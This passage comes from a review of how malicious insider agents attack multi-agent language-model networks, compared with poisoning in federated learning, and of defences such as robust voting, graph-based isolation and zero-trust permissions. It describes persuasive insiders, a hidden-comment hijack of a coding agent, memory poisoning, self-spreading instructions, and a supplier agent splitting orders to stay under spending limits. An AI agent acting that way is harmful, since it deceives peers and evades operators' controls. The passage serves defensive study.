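| SAC | 25.1% | 13.7% | 68.3% | 36.8% |
| Adversarial training | Not tested | Not tested | 71.3% | 68.8% |

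The filters helped somewhat in the debate, but even the best left accuracy more than 20 percentage points below normal. A well-written argument for a wrong answer looks much like one for the right answer. In the position game, CP-WBFT made agreement much more common when there was no attack but didn't protect against the insider. SAC made agreement less common even without an attack.

Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 25.4% to 68.8%, almost exactly the level with no attack and no defence. The training used attacks from an earlier version of the insider, so the agents had not simply memorised the final version's arguments. Against the strongest earlier attack, the trained agents' accuracy was 68.1%, compared with 42.8% for untrained agents.

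The training rewards agents for keeping their answers, whether or not those answers are correct. This could stop them from learning from a peer that is right, which would defeat the purpose of a debate. On these questions, though, the trained agents were slightly more accurate than the original agents when there was no attack. The risk may be greater in a network where one agent has information that the others lack. If only one hospital's agent has seen a patient's earlier scans, the others should change their answers when it tells them what the scans show.

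The defence also requires access to the honest agents' model weights. An operator who runs all the honest agents on an open model can fine-tune them, but if the agents have different owners, each owner would have to do so. Ju and colleagues didn't retrain the insider against the hardened agents or test several insiders working together. An insider that practised against a stand-in for the hardened agents might find arguments that still persuade them, just as adaptive attackers found ways around many defences in federated learning.

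## Does the argument about admission carry over to agents?

The insider in Ju and colleagues' debates was an ordinary member of the group and used only its right to send messages. A malicious hospital in federated learning likewise uses only its right to send updates. This suggests that operators make the same mistake in both settings, by taking admission as proof of trustworthiness. The argument has four premises:

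1. Admission checks a participant's identity or eligibility, not its conduct.
2. After admission, the system uses the participant's contributions at face value.
3. A single contribution is hard to check.
4. One accepted contribution can change what the other participants do.

The conclusion that admission should not confer trust depends on all four premises. If contributions were easy to check, the system could catch bad ones no matter who sent them. If a bad contribution affected nobody else, accepting it would do little harm.

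### Who draws the comparison

*From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than thirty kinds of attack on agents and links them to federated learning in several short passages. One describes Fang and colleagues' attack on robust rules and adds that similar attacks could corrupt individual agents' models, with the damage spreading when the system combines them into a global model. This is still federated learning, with agents as the clients, whereas the agents in the previous section exchanged messages and never merged their models.

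Ferrag and colleagues also suggest testing multi-agent systems with FedSecurity, a set of tools for simulating attacks on federated learning, but they don't explain why the results would apply to agents. In a passage on open problems, they put multi-agent and federated systems under one heading and name attacks on each, but they don't argue that the attacks succeed for the same reason. One remedy they propose there is to verify every agent's "integrity and alignment" before another agent delegates a task to it. That would be another entry check, and they give no method for verifying alignment. Elsewhere, they do recommend that each agent validate its inputs, which is closer to what the argument about admission calls for.

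Other researchers borrow specific ideas. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) adapts the definition of a Byzantine participant to language-model agents. Its definition includes agents that follow the rules but give wrong answers, since their peers can't distinguish honest errors from manipulation. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) starts from Krum, medians and similar rules, but warns that they were designed for gradients and model updates, so they need separate testing on agents.

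The two settings also overlap. In *PFedMA* (2026), each federated client hosts an agent with its own private data, and the system judges the agents' reliability partly from their responses. *FoggyTrust* (2026) points to another connection, since a group of agents may rely on a vision model trained by federated learning. A poisoned update to that model could mislead agents that never exchange a message with the attacker.

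### What admission checks

The first premise holds in both settings. Google's phone system verifies the device but not what its owner types, and the proposed systems for identifying agents have the same limit. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) describes registries that vouch for an agent's owner, certificates, published description and current status, but acknowledges that they do not guarantee correct answers or benign behaviour after registration. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) treats identity and admission credentials as one part of a network's trustworthiness, and recommends reporting several measures instead of a single trust score.

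An operator could object that admission can also cover conduct. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) requires that other organisations be able to check which model and prompt an agent is running, because its behaviour depends on both. In federated learning, attestation can similarly show that a client ran the agreed training program.

This kind of check establishes less about an agent than about a client. A client's update follows almost entirely from the shared model, the training program and the client's data, all of which are fixed before training starts. An agent's next action also depends on whatever it reads after the check. Manifold hijacked a coding agent with a hidden comment, without changing the agent's model or system prompt, so inspecting the agent beforehand would have found nothing wrong.

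Admission does provide some evidence about conduct. A licensed hospital with a contract and a reputation is less likely to sabotage a model than an anonymous account. But admission doesn't show which of the hospital's contributions are sound or whether somebody has since taken over its computer.

### Whether systems take contributions at face value

The second premise is wrong about federated learning research. Blanchard and colleagues assumed in 2017 that some clients might send anything at all, and many later papers make the same assumption. *DP2Guard* (2025), a scheme for industrial devices, allows up to half of the clients to be malicious. The premise fits default deployments better, since most platforms that Chen and colleagues surveyed list no robust aggregation rule.

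However, robust rules do not remove the need for admission. If an operator believes that at most three of ten hospitals are malicious, that belief is based on how the consortium chose its members. The operator no longer has to trust each hospital but still has to trust the group as a whole.

Until recently, the premise was a fair description of agent software. According to *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025), existing frameworks ignored Byzantine behaviour, and most treated errors as hallucinations, which are false statements a model produces by mistake. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) cites studies in which labels and message roles changed how agents weighed and corrected information. It treats an agent's displayed identity as untrusted input and examines how much authority other agents grant the agent because of it.

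Agents don't accept everything their peers tell them, as the failed attacks in Lupinacci and colleagues' and Ju and colleagues' experiments showed. In plain averaging, the formula fixes each client's weight, so an operator can work out how much any update will count. But how much an agent relies on a peer's message depends on the agent's model, prompt and tools, and on the wording of the message. The operator has to measure this by experiment, and the result may change when the model changes.

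### Whether anyone can check a contribution

*FoggyTrust* attributes the weakness of federated learning to the server's inability to see the data behind an update. The best evidence against this comes from Tao and colleagues, whose probe detected malicious updates without that data, at least for a kind of attack it had been trained on.

The third premise is weaker for agents, because people and other agents can read their messages. If an agent reports that 17 boxes at $23 each cost $371, its peer can multiply and get $391. If it says that a contract allows cancellation within 30 days, the peer can look up the clause. A reader can't check an update of a million weights this way.

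Reading a message doesn't always help, though. The language model that read Ju and colleagues' debates rarely identified the insider. Many useful messages are summaries or judgements, and checking them can mean redoing the work. If one agent reads 400 pages of tender documents and recommends a bidder, another agent can confirm the recommendation only by reading most of those pages, which leaves little point in delegating the task. An operator can check a sample of messages, but an insider that rarely lies may escape detection.

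*When Latent Agents Lie* studies agents that exchange parts of a language model's internal state instead of text. These carry more information than a written summary, but nobody can read them, so the advantage over federated learning largely disappears.

### How far one contribution reaches

A single malicious client can set a plain average to any value, and one insider was enough to turn most of Ju and colleagues' debates. In both settings, the fourth premise is true when nobody has limited a participant's influence, but the system's design can limit it. Clipping restricts how far one update can move the shared model, and the insider failed when it could message only one other agent.

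Even where all four premises hold, the same remedy may not work in both settings, because messages behave differently from updates.

#### Language has no median

Robust rules sort numbers or measure distances between them, but there is no comparable way to take the middle of five paragraphs.

*Can Textual Gradient Work in Federated Learning?* (2025) addresses this in a system whose clients send the server improved prompts instead of numerical updates. One method joined all the prompts, which can exceed the amount of text a model accepts, and the other summarised them. Neither is robust in the way a median is, because joining the prompts passes on a malicious one in full, and summarising them requires a model to read it. Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, show that summaries are vulnerable. Two malicious agents in a group of ten got their chosen answer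 into the final result for 49% of news tasks, without knowing the other agents' answers or how the system combined them.

An operator can still choose one of the existing answers. Wang and colleagues convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and select the answer closest to its neighbours, as Krum does with updates. This method stopped nearly all the attacks they tried. It works when honest agents give similar answers to the same question, but it shares Krum's weakness. *When Latent Agents Lie* points out that an honest specialist can be an outlier because it saw information the others didn't. Choosing the most typical answer then discards what the specialist learned.

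#### A rejected message can still have an effect

If the server rejects an update, the shared model ends the round as if the client had never sent it. In a debate, however, the other agents read the insider's argument before anyone counts the votes, which is how Ju and colleagues' insider could change the majority's answer without having a vote.

This difference comes more from how the network is arranged than from the use of language. In Wang and colleagues' system, the agents in a group answer a manager separately and don't read one another's work, so the manager can discard an answer before it influences the other agents. But this arrangement also prevents the agents from correcting each other's mistakes, which is the purpose of a debate.

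Memory can preserve a bad message for longer. Ferrag and colleagues describe an attack in which an attacker asks an agent a series of questions worded to make it store false reasoning in its memory. In their example, the agent learns to treat order A as order B, so when a customer later asks about order A, it gives the delivery date for order B. Removing the attacker from the network wouldn't correct the stored record.

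#### Averaging dilutes, but relaying can amplify

With ten equal clients, the server divides each update by ten, but an agent's message reaches every recipient in full. If an agent messages three peers and each forwards the text to three more, 12 agents have received it. Ferrag and colleagues' survey includes Corba, an attack that uses harmless-looking instructions to spread through a network this way and exhaust its computing resources.

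Relaying doesn't always amplify a message. In Ju and colleagues' experiments, persuasion weakened along a chain of agents, perhaps because each agent restated the argument in its own words. A self-copying instruction, by contrast, stays the same as it spreads.

*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) warns that a compromised agent can also behave differently towards different peers. It might tell one peer that a payment has cleared and another that it has failed. Each message is plausible by itself, so the peers will notice the contradiction only if they compare messages. A federated client cannot do this because it sends only one update per round, to one server.

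#### Agents built on one model may fail together

An honest majority protects a group only if the honest members don't all fail at once. Suppose each of ten agents has a 20% chance of obeying a certain malicious instruction. If their reactions are independent, the chance that at least five of them obey is about 3%. If all ten run on the same model and react identically, there is a 20% chance that they all obey. Real agents fall somewhere in between, because their prompts differ and their responses vary at random.

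The number of malicious members can therefore change during a task. Guarantees for robust aggregation assume that it stays within the limit $f$. An operator who admitted nine honest agents and one malicious one might have a malicious majority an hour later without admitting anyone else. Federated learning has a milder form of this problem, for example when many honest clients download the same poisoned dataset.

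When agents share a model, their agreement is also weaker evidence that they are right. Wang and colleagues assume that honest answers lie close to the correct one, and their measurements support this. But they drew the agents' models at random from a pool of six, three of which were versions of GPT-5.6. One of those three, GPT-5.6-Sol, also wrote the reference answers. A model from another company checked the reference answers to the main tasks, but some of the measured agreement may still arise because related models answer in similar ways.

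#### Agents can act immediately

In federated learning, the operator can test an updated model before anyone uses it and go back to an earlier version if the test fails. An agent that accepts a bad message may pay an invoice or delete a file within seconds, and restoring an earlier version of the agent won't undo either action. The harm from one message therefore depends on what its recipients are permitted to do as well as on how many agents it reaches.

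### A supplier's agent in a purchasing network

Suppose a manufacturer has three AI agents for purchasing. One works out which parts the factory needs, one compares suppliers' offers, and one places orders of up to $20,000 without human approval. The manufacturer admits a valve supplier's agent to the network to send offers and answer questions. The supplier is a real company with a good record, and its agent passes every check.

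*AI Identity* (2026) describes several checks that the manufacturer might use. In Google's A2A protocol for communication between agents, each agent publishes an Agent Card that states who operates it and what it can do. Two computers can prove their identities to each other through mutual TLS, a form of encrypted connection. An access token shows that an agent may use a particular service. The manufacturer could also demand proof of the agent's model and prompt, as *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* proposes. The supplier can also sign its messages so that the recipient can later prove who sent them, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

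| Check | What the manufacturer learns | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Card | What the supplier claims about its agent | Whether the claims are true, since no third party confirms them |
| Mutual TLS | It is connected to the supplier's computer | Who started a request that came through other agents |
| Access token | The agent may use the offer system | Whether someone has tricked the agent into misusing its access |
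| Proof of model and prompt | The supplier is running the approved agent | How the agent will respond to text it reads later |
| Signed message | The supplier's key signed the message | Whether the message is true |

*VET Your Agent* (2025) adds that A2A and similar schemes attach credentials to a service's network address and assume that whoever runs the computer is honest. Here the supplier runs the computer, so unless the manufacturer requires proof of which program is running, the supplier could have a different program write the messages and send them under the approved agent's credentials.

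Now suppose the supplier's agent sends four signed messages:

- "Our valve costs $48."
- "We have 3,000 in stock."
- "Our competitor's valve failed a safety inspection last month."
- "Your finance department has approved a larger order."

*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) gives three tests for claims that robots send one another, which also work here. The recipient should establish who issued the claim, whether the sender has the authority to make it, and whether independent evidence supports it. All four messages pass the first test. The supplier has the authority to state its own price, and the manufacturer can hold it to the offer. The supplier also has the authority to report its own stock, but it has a reason to exaggerate, and the manufacturer can't easily see the warehouse. It has no special authority on a competitor's valve, although a public inspection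 record might settle the matter. It has no authority to say what the manufacturer's finance department has approved, but that department's records would show whether the approval exists.

Robust aggregation would help little. Nine other suppliers can't outvote this one about what is in its warehouse, and as its competitors they have their own reasons to mislead. The supplier needn't be malicious either, because a sales agent is supposed to favour its owner, whereas ten hospitals all want an accurate model. The line between good salesmanship and manipulation is much less clear than the line between training a model and sabotaging it.

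The most serious risk comes from the manufacturer's own agents. If the comparing agent writes in its summary that the competitor's valve failed an inspection, the ordering agent receives the claim from another of the manufacturer's agents and may not know that it came from the supplier. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, describe this kind of failure, in which one agent makes a mistake and the next assumes it is valid. They compiled their list of threats using generative AI and had an expert review it, so the list shows that the failure is plausible but not how often it happens.

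The ordering agent might then place six orders of $18,000 each, because the supplier's agent has argued that smaller deliveries are safer. The total is $108,000, but every order is within the limit. Chu calls such attacks emergent, because the harm comes from a combination of authorised actions and not from any one of them. The supplier's agent could cause this harm without permission to place orders, because it only had to influence an agent that had permission.

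The conclusion that admission should not confer trust is therefore too broad here. Admission gives the manufacturer good reason to accept the supplier's price, because it knows which company to hold to the offer. It gives no reason to believe what the supplier says about a competitor or about the manufacturer's own finances. It gives some reason to believe the stock figure, but less than for the price, because if the valves don't arrive, the manufacturer can prove who promised them but the factory may already have stopped for lack of parts.

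## Limiting the harm an admitted agent can do

An operator who can't tell which of an agent's messages to believe can still limit the harm a bad message can do. The operator can combine several agents' answers, restrict which agents can message which others, isolate agents that behave suspiciously, and narrow what each agent is allowed to do. These measures all have counterparts in federated learning, and they all give up some of the benefit of having agents cooperate.

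### Voting among seven agents

Suppose a manufacturer asks seven agents which of many valves fits a pump, and buys the one with the most votes. Two of the seven are malicious and always vote for the same wrong valve. Each honest agent is right 80% of the time. The table shows how often the right valve wins, counting a tie as a failure.

| Honest agents' errors | Seven honest agents | Five honest, two malicious |
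|---|---|---|
| Independent, and every wrong answer is different | Over 99.9% | 94.2% |
| Independent, but every wrong answer is the one the attackers chose | 96.7% | 73.7% |
| Shared: all the agents are wrong on the same questions, with the same answer | 80% | 80% |

If the honest agents' mistakes are spread across different answers, three correct votes are enough to beat the two malicious ones. If the honest agents tend to make the mistake the attackers are voting for, each mistake adds a vote to the attackers' side. Four of the five honest agents then have to be right, which makes the vote less accurate than a single honest agent.

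When the five honest agents all make the same errors, they always vote together and outvote the two malicious agents. But the vote is then no more accurate than asking one honest agent. An attacker who knows which questions mislead the honest agents can make the vote go wrong without controlling any votes, by getting those questions asked.

Real models often make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one.

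*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a correlated group is worth:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

Here $N$ is the number of agents and $\rho$ is the correlation between their votes. If $\rho$ is 0.5, seven agents are equivalent to 1.75 independent ones, and a hundred are still equivalent to slightly less than two. Using models from different companies should help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations between models from the same developer. It also found higher correlations among more accurate models, so votes may become more correlated as models improve.

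The operator can also require more than a simple majority to approve consequential actions, such as large orders. If an order needs five of the seven votes instead of four, the attackers need three honest agents to vote with them instead of two. If the honest agents err independently, the attackers' chance of getting a bad order approved falls from 26% to 6%. But if the attackers also vote against good orders, the share of good orders that pass falls from 74% to 33%, because all five honest agents then have to be right.

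The best voting threshold depends on which mistake does more harm and on how often the agents err together. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fitted a model of shared errors to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks and used it to choose thresholds. Shared errors could change which threshold was best, so an operator who assumes that agents err independently may choose the wrong one.

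### Agreement without a vote counter

If the agents have no manager they all trust to count the votes, they need Byzantine agreement, a procedure by which honest machines settle on one value even if malicious ones send arbitrary messages. The classical guarantee requires fewer than a third of the machines to be malicious, so at most two of seven machines can be malicious.

That guarantee applies to programs that follow an exact procedure. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested whether language-model agents can reach agreement through conversation. Each honest agent started with a random number from 0 to 50, and they had up to 50 rounds to settle on one of their starting numbers. None had a reason to prefer a particular number.

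The agents succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs without an attacker. Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller one in 15.8%. Groups of 16 did worse than groups of four. An ordinary program could solve this version of the game in one round, for example by having every agent adopt the lowest number proposed.

When Berdoz and colleagues added one to four malicious agents to a group of eight honest ones, even a single attacker sharply reduced the success rate. When the honest agents failed, they usually ran out of time rather than settling on an invalid number, so the harm was mainly delay. Even with no attacker present, mentioning that there might be one reduced Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

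These results come from small models and a single attack strategy, but they suggest that operators should leave the agreement procedure to conventional software and use language models only to produce the answers. Agreement ensures only that the honest agents act on the same answer, which may still be false.

### Medians of scores

Voting works when agents choose from a list, but not when they write reports. One solution is to have other agents score each report and combine the scores with a robust rule. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* proposes DecentLLMs, in which worker agents answer a question separately and evaluator agents score each answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as factual and logical consistency. The system takes the geometric median of the evaluators' scores for each answer and returns the answer with the highest result.

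In one example, eight honest evaluators scored ten answers while malicious evaluators gave full marks to a malicious worker's answer and zero to the rest. The system still chose a correct answer with six malicious evaluators, but chose the malicious worker's answer with seven. Seven of 15 is a minority, so the bound given earlier for robust rules still applies to the geometric median, but it is weak because the median can lie up to 16 times as far from the honest average as the typical honest score does.

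The attack was also easy to spot. The malicious worker inserted advertisements and changed numbers, and no honest evaluator gave its answer more than 39 out of 100. The evaluators had more trouble with honest mistakes. One wrong answer received a final score of 83.0, while one correct answer received 55.6. A robust rule can limit the influence of dishonest evaluators, but it can't correct a misjudgement that honest evaluators share.

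*RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) tested the geometric median on a larger scale, with 13 models as judges and up to half of the scores corrupted. When each corrupted score looked plausible on its own but the combination didn't, the geometric median reduced the error by about 19% compared with averaging. It reduced the error by up to three orders of magnitude when corrupted scores were far outside the permitted range, but a simple range check would also have removed those scores. Averaging was more accurate when judges made only ordinary random errors.

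### Choosing the most typical answer

SecMAS, Wang and colleagues' version of Krum for written answers, works without evaluators. When set to tolerate up to two malicious agents out of ten, it compares each answer with the six others closest to it in meaning.

Wang and colleagues tested SecMAS, a method of combining agents' answers, on 500 tasks in education, finance, healthcare, law and news. The attacker improved its malicious answers over 15 rounds of practice against a copy of the system. Such attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time against other methods of combining answers, but their success rate stayed near zero against SecMAS, even when the attacker knew the combining rule and every honest answer.

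Wang and colleagues also prove a guarantee, but it is much weaker than these results. If every honest answer has a similarity of at least $1-\epsilon$ to the correct one, the chosen answer has a similarity of more than

$$1 - C^2\epsilon, \qquad C = 1 + 2\sqrt{\frac{m-f-2}{m-2f-1}}$$

where $m$ is the number of agents and $f$ the number of malicious ones. For ten agents with two malicious, $C^2$ is about 10.2. If honest answers have a similarity of 0.95 to the correct one, the theorem promises only 0.49 for the chosen answer.

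A rule that compares reports by meaning can also miss a critical detail. Two purchasing reports that differ only in whether a valve withstands 16 or 60 bar of pressure are almost the same text, so a malicious report with the wrong figure might well be the most typical of the ten. In their targeted attacks, Wang and colleagues chose false answers that differed substantially from the correct ones, so their results may overstate how well this kind of rule works. The attack in A Little Is Enough exploits the same weakness in federated learning by keeping malicious updates within the variation among honest ones. The operator can reduce the risk by extracting prices, quantities and other critical values from the reports and comparing them separately.

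### Who may message whom

The operator can also limit an insider's reach. In ordinary federated learning, clients send updates only to the server. Agent networks often have many more links, which can carry corrections as well as false information.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared several arrangements of seven agents, six of them labelled malicious. In one version of its method, a classifier estimates each model's confidence in its answer from the model's internal state. Agents then adopt the answer of a more confident neighbour. Only the honest agent had the right answer at the start. The table shows the share of all seven agents that had it at the end.

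| Arrangement | Agents with the right answer |
|---|---|
| Everyone linked to everyone | 100% |
| Star with the honest agent at the centre | 100% |
| Tree | 57% |
| Chain | 43% |
| Star with a malicious agent at the centre | 29% |

These percentages match the share of the seven agents made up of the honest agent and its immediate neighbours. In the chain, for example, the honest agent has two neighbours, and three of seven is 43%. So the supposedly malicious agents must have adopted the right answer as soon as a neighbour offered it, which a real attacker wouldn't do. The experiment, which used ten hand-picked questions per task, shows how links help agents that are mistaken rather than malicious. It provides little evidence about sabotage, despite the paper's claim that the method withstands 85.7% malicious agents.

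*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* tested agents that lie about their confidence. Its own method, SAC, ignores what senders claim about themselves. In each round, an agent does the following:

1. It scores its own answer and each neighbour's answer for correctness.
2. It discards up to $F$ of the lowest-scoring neighbours, but only those that score below its own answer.
3. It revises its answer using the rest.

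This requires a fairly dense network, because an agent that has three neighbours and discards three has nobody left to learn from. The paper requires that, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with $F+1$ or more neighbours outside the group. The honest agents then stay connected after filtering. This is an advantage over simply cutting links, but the messages they keep may still be false.

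In the hardest test, four honest agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol faced three malicious ones on competition mathematics. The honest majority gave the right answer 93.3% of the time with SAC and 10.0% with the version of Zheng and colleagues' method that relies on agents' stated confidence. But the honest agents had solved every problem before exchanging any messages, so a simple vote on their first answers would have scored 100%. SAC therefore reduced the harm from exchanging messages but did not prevent all of it.

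Talking helped more when the honest agents differed in ability. In one arrangement with one malicious agent, SAC raised the weaker agents' accuracy on 500 mathematics problems from 43% to 60% and the stronger agents' from 68% to 71%. Six rounds among seven agents take 91 calls to a language model, compared with seven for a vote.

The malicious agents in these tests repeated answers from a weaker model. SAC gave only limited protection against Ju and colleagues' more persuasive insider, but that insider failed when it could message only one agent. This suggests that the manufacturer could put its own agent at the centre and link the supplier's agent only to that one. But the supplier then couldn't correct misunderstandings elsewhere in the network, and an attacker who took over the central agent could influence every other agent.

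### Isolating suspicious agents

The operator can cut an agent's links when it starts to behave suspiciously, rather than fix all the links in advance. *G-Safeguard* (2025) treats the network as a graph, with agents as points and messages as the lines between them. At the end of each round, a classifier estimates the probability that each agent is under attack, using what the agents wrote and how messages flowed between them. Tracking the flow can help because an attack spreads between agents. If three agents begin to repeat a strange claim just after hearing from the same peer, that pattern is more informative than any one message.

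Flagged agents lose their outgoing links, so they can still receive messages but can't influence other agents. *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (2026) rebuilt G-Safeguard for a recommendation system in which some agents represent users and others represent products. The rebuilt version reduced the spread of the attack among the user agents in every case tested. Like the probe for malicious updates in federated instruction tuning, the classifier learns from labelled examples of attacks, so it may miss new kinds. GUARDIAN, which *A Survey on AgentOps* (2025) describes, compresses the whole graph, reconstructs it and looks for the parts that were reconstructed poorly. This can expose unusual behaviour, which isn't always malicious.

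False alarms are a serious problem because the system checks every agent in every round. Suppose a detector wrongly flags an honest agent in 1% of checks, and the errors are independent. With seven honest agents and ten rounds, it has about a 50% chance of isolating at least one of them. In Ju and colleagues' debates, the language model that looked for insiders raised a false alarm in about a fifth of the debates that had no insider.

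False alarms can also help the attacker. In a group with five honest and two malicious agents, isolating two honest agents reduces the honest majority to three to two. An insider might cause this deliberately by getting honest agents to repeat suspicious text. Similarly, in federated learning, FLAME may discard an honest hospital's update because the hospital's patients are unusual. It is safer to hold a flagged agent's consequential requests until somebody has checked them, while letting it continue with harmless work.

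### What an identified agent may do

The methods so far are meant to stop agents from believing bad messages. The operator can also limit the harm when an agent does believe one. This requires separating authentication, which establishes who sent a request, from authorisation, which decides whether the sender may have what it asks for.

Agent protocols such as A2A mainly help with authentication. A valid signature shows that a message came from the holder of the supplier's key and that nobody has altered it since. The signature doesn't make a claim true or give the supplier the authority to make it, as the supplier's four messages illustrated. Signed identities play the same role as device checks in federated learning, and they leave the insider problem unsolved for the same reason.

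Zero trust is an approach to authorisation that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out in Special Publication 800-207. An organisation should decide on each access request separately and grant only what the task needs, even when the user or device is already inside the network. In the manufacturer's purchasing network, this could mean the following rules, which ordinary software enforces outside the language models.

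| Request or claim | Rule | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's agent submits an offer | It can write to the offer system and nowhere else | A bad offer in persuasive language |
| The ordering agent places an order | Orders to one supplier can't exceed $20,000 a week in total | One unnecessary order of up to $20,000 a week |
| "Your finance department has approved a larger order" | The software looks for the approval in the finance department's records | Somebody deceives the finance department |
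| "Our competitor's valve failed an inspection" | The claim keeps the label "from a rival supplier" until somebody finds the inspection record | The record is missing or out of date |

The weekly limit would allow the first of the six $18,000 orders in the earlier example and block the rest. It works like norm clipping and has the same weakness, which is that an attacker can repeatedly do a permitted amount of harm. The limit would also delay a genuine emergency order for $30,000.

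Some experimental evidence supports narrow permissions. In Lupinacci and colleagues' follow-up test, replacing the terminal with a tool for checking network addresses stopped harmful commands from peers, but not those from users or documents. The tool itself therefore has to reject extra commands, because the operator can't rely on the model to do so.

Provenance labels, which record where a piece of information came from, are harder to maintain. The comparing agent may read offers from ten suppliers and write one summary. If the model chooses which labels to keep, a supplier might persuade it to drop one. If the software attaches all ten labels to everything in the summary, nearly every order will count as depending on unverified claims and need a check. The manufacturer can avoid some of this by passing prices and delivery dates to the ordering agent as separate fields, each with its own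 label. Records of each client's updates have a similar use in federated learning, where FedRecover needs them to remove a malicious client's influence later.

Human approval is a natural safeguard for consequential actions, but it becomes less effective when people have to approve too much. Nguyen and colleagues describe a workflow in which five agents turn one operation into five approval requests, and reviewers start to click "Approve All". An attacker can wait for a busy period, or submit a request on Friday evening if the system automatically approves unanswered requests after two hours. A request may also say "Update customer record" without showing that it will change a live database. These scenarios are plausible, but they come from an AI-assisted list of threats rather than from measurements. They still support refusing a request when nobody answers in time, showing the reviewer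 the actual action, and reserving human approval for actions that could do serious harm or are hard to undo.

Current guidance covers these problems only partly. Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. The highest score, 65.3%, went to the Agentic Security Initiative of OWASP, an organisation that publishes guidance on software security. They also report that no framework covers a majority of any threat category, so this figure is probably an average score and not the share of threats covered. NIST's AI guidance includes a risk management framework and a classification of attacks on machine learning, but Nguyen and colleagues argue that most existing frameworks assume more predictable systems than agent networks.

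Defences against slow attacks are also difficult to test. Among the benchmarks surveyed, Chu found none for attacks that span sessions, such as a false record that an agent stores in memory and uses weeks later. By then, every request that relies on the record may come from an honest agent with a valid signature and the right permissions.
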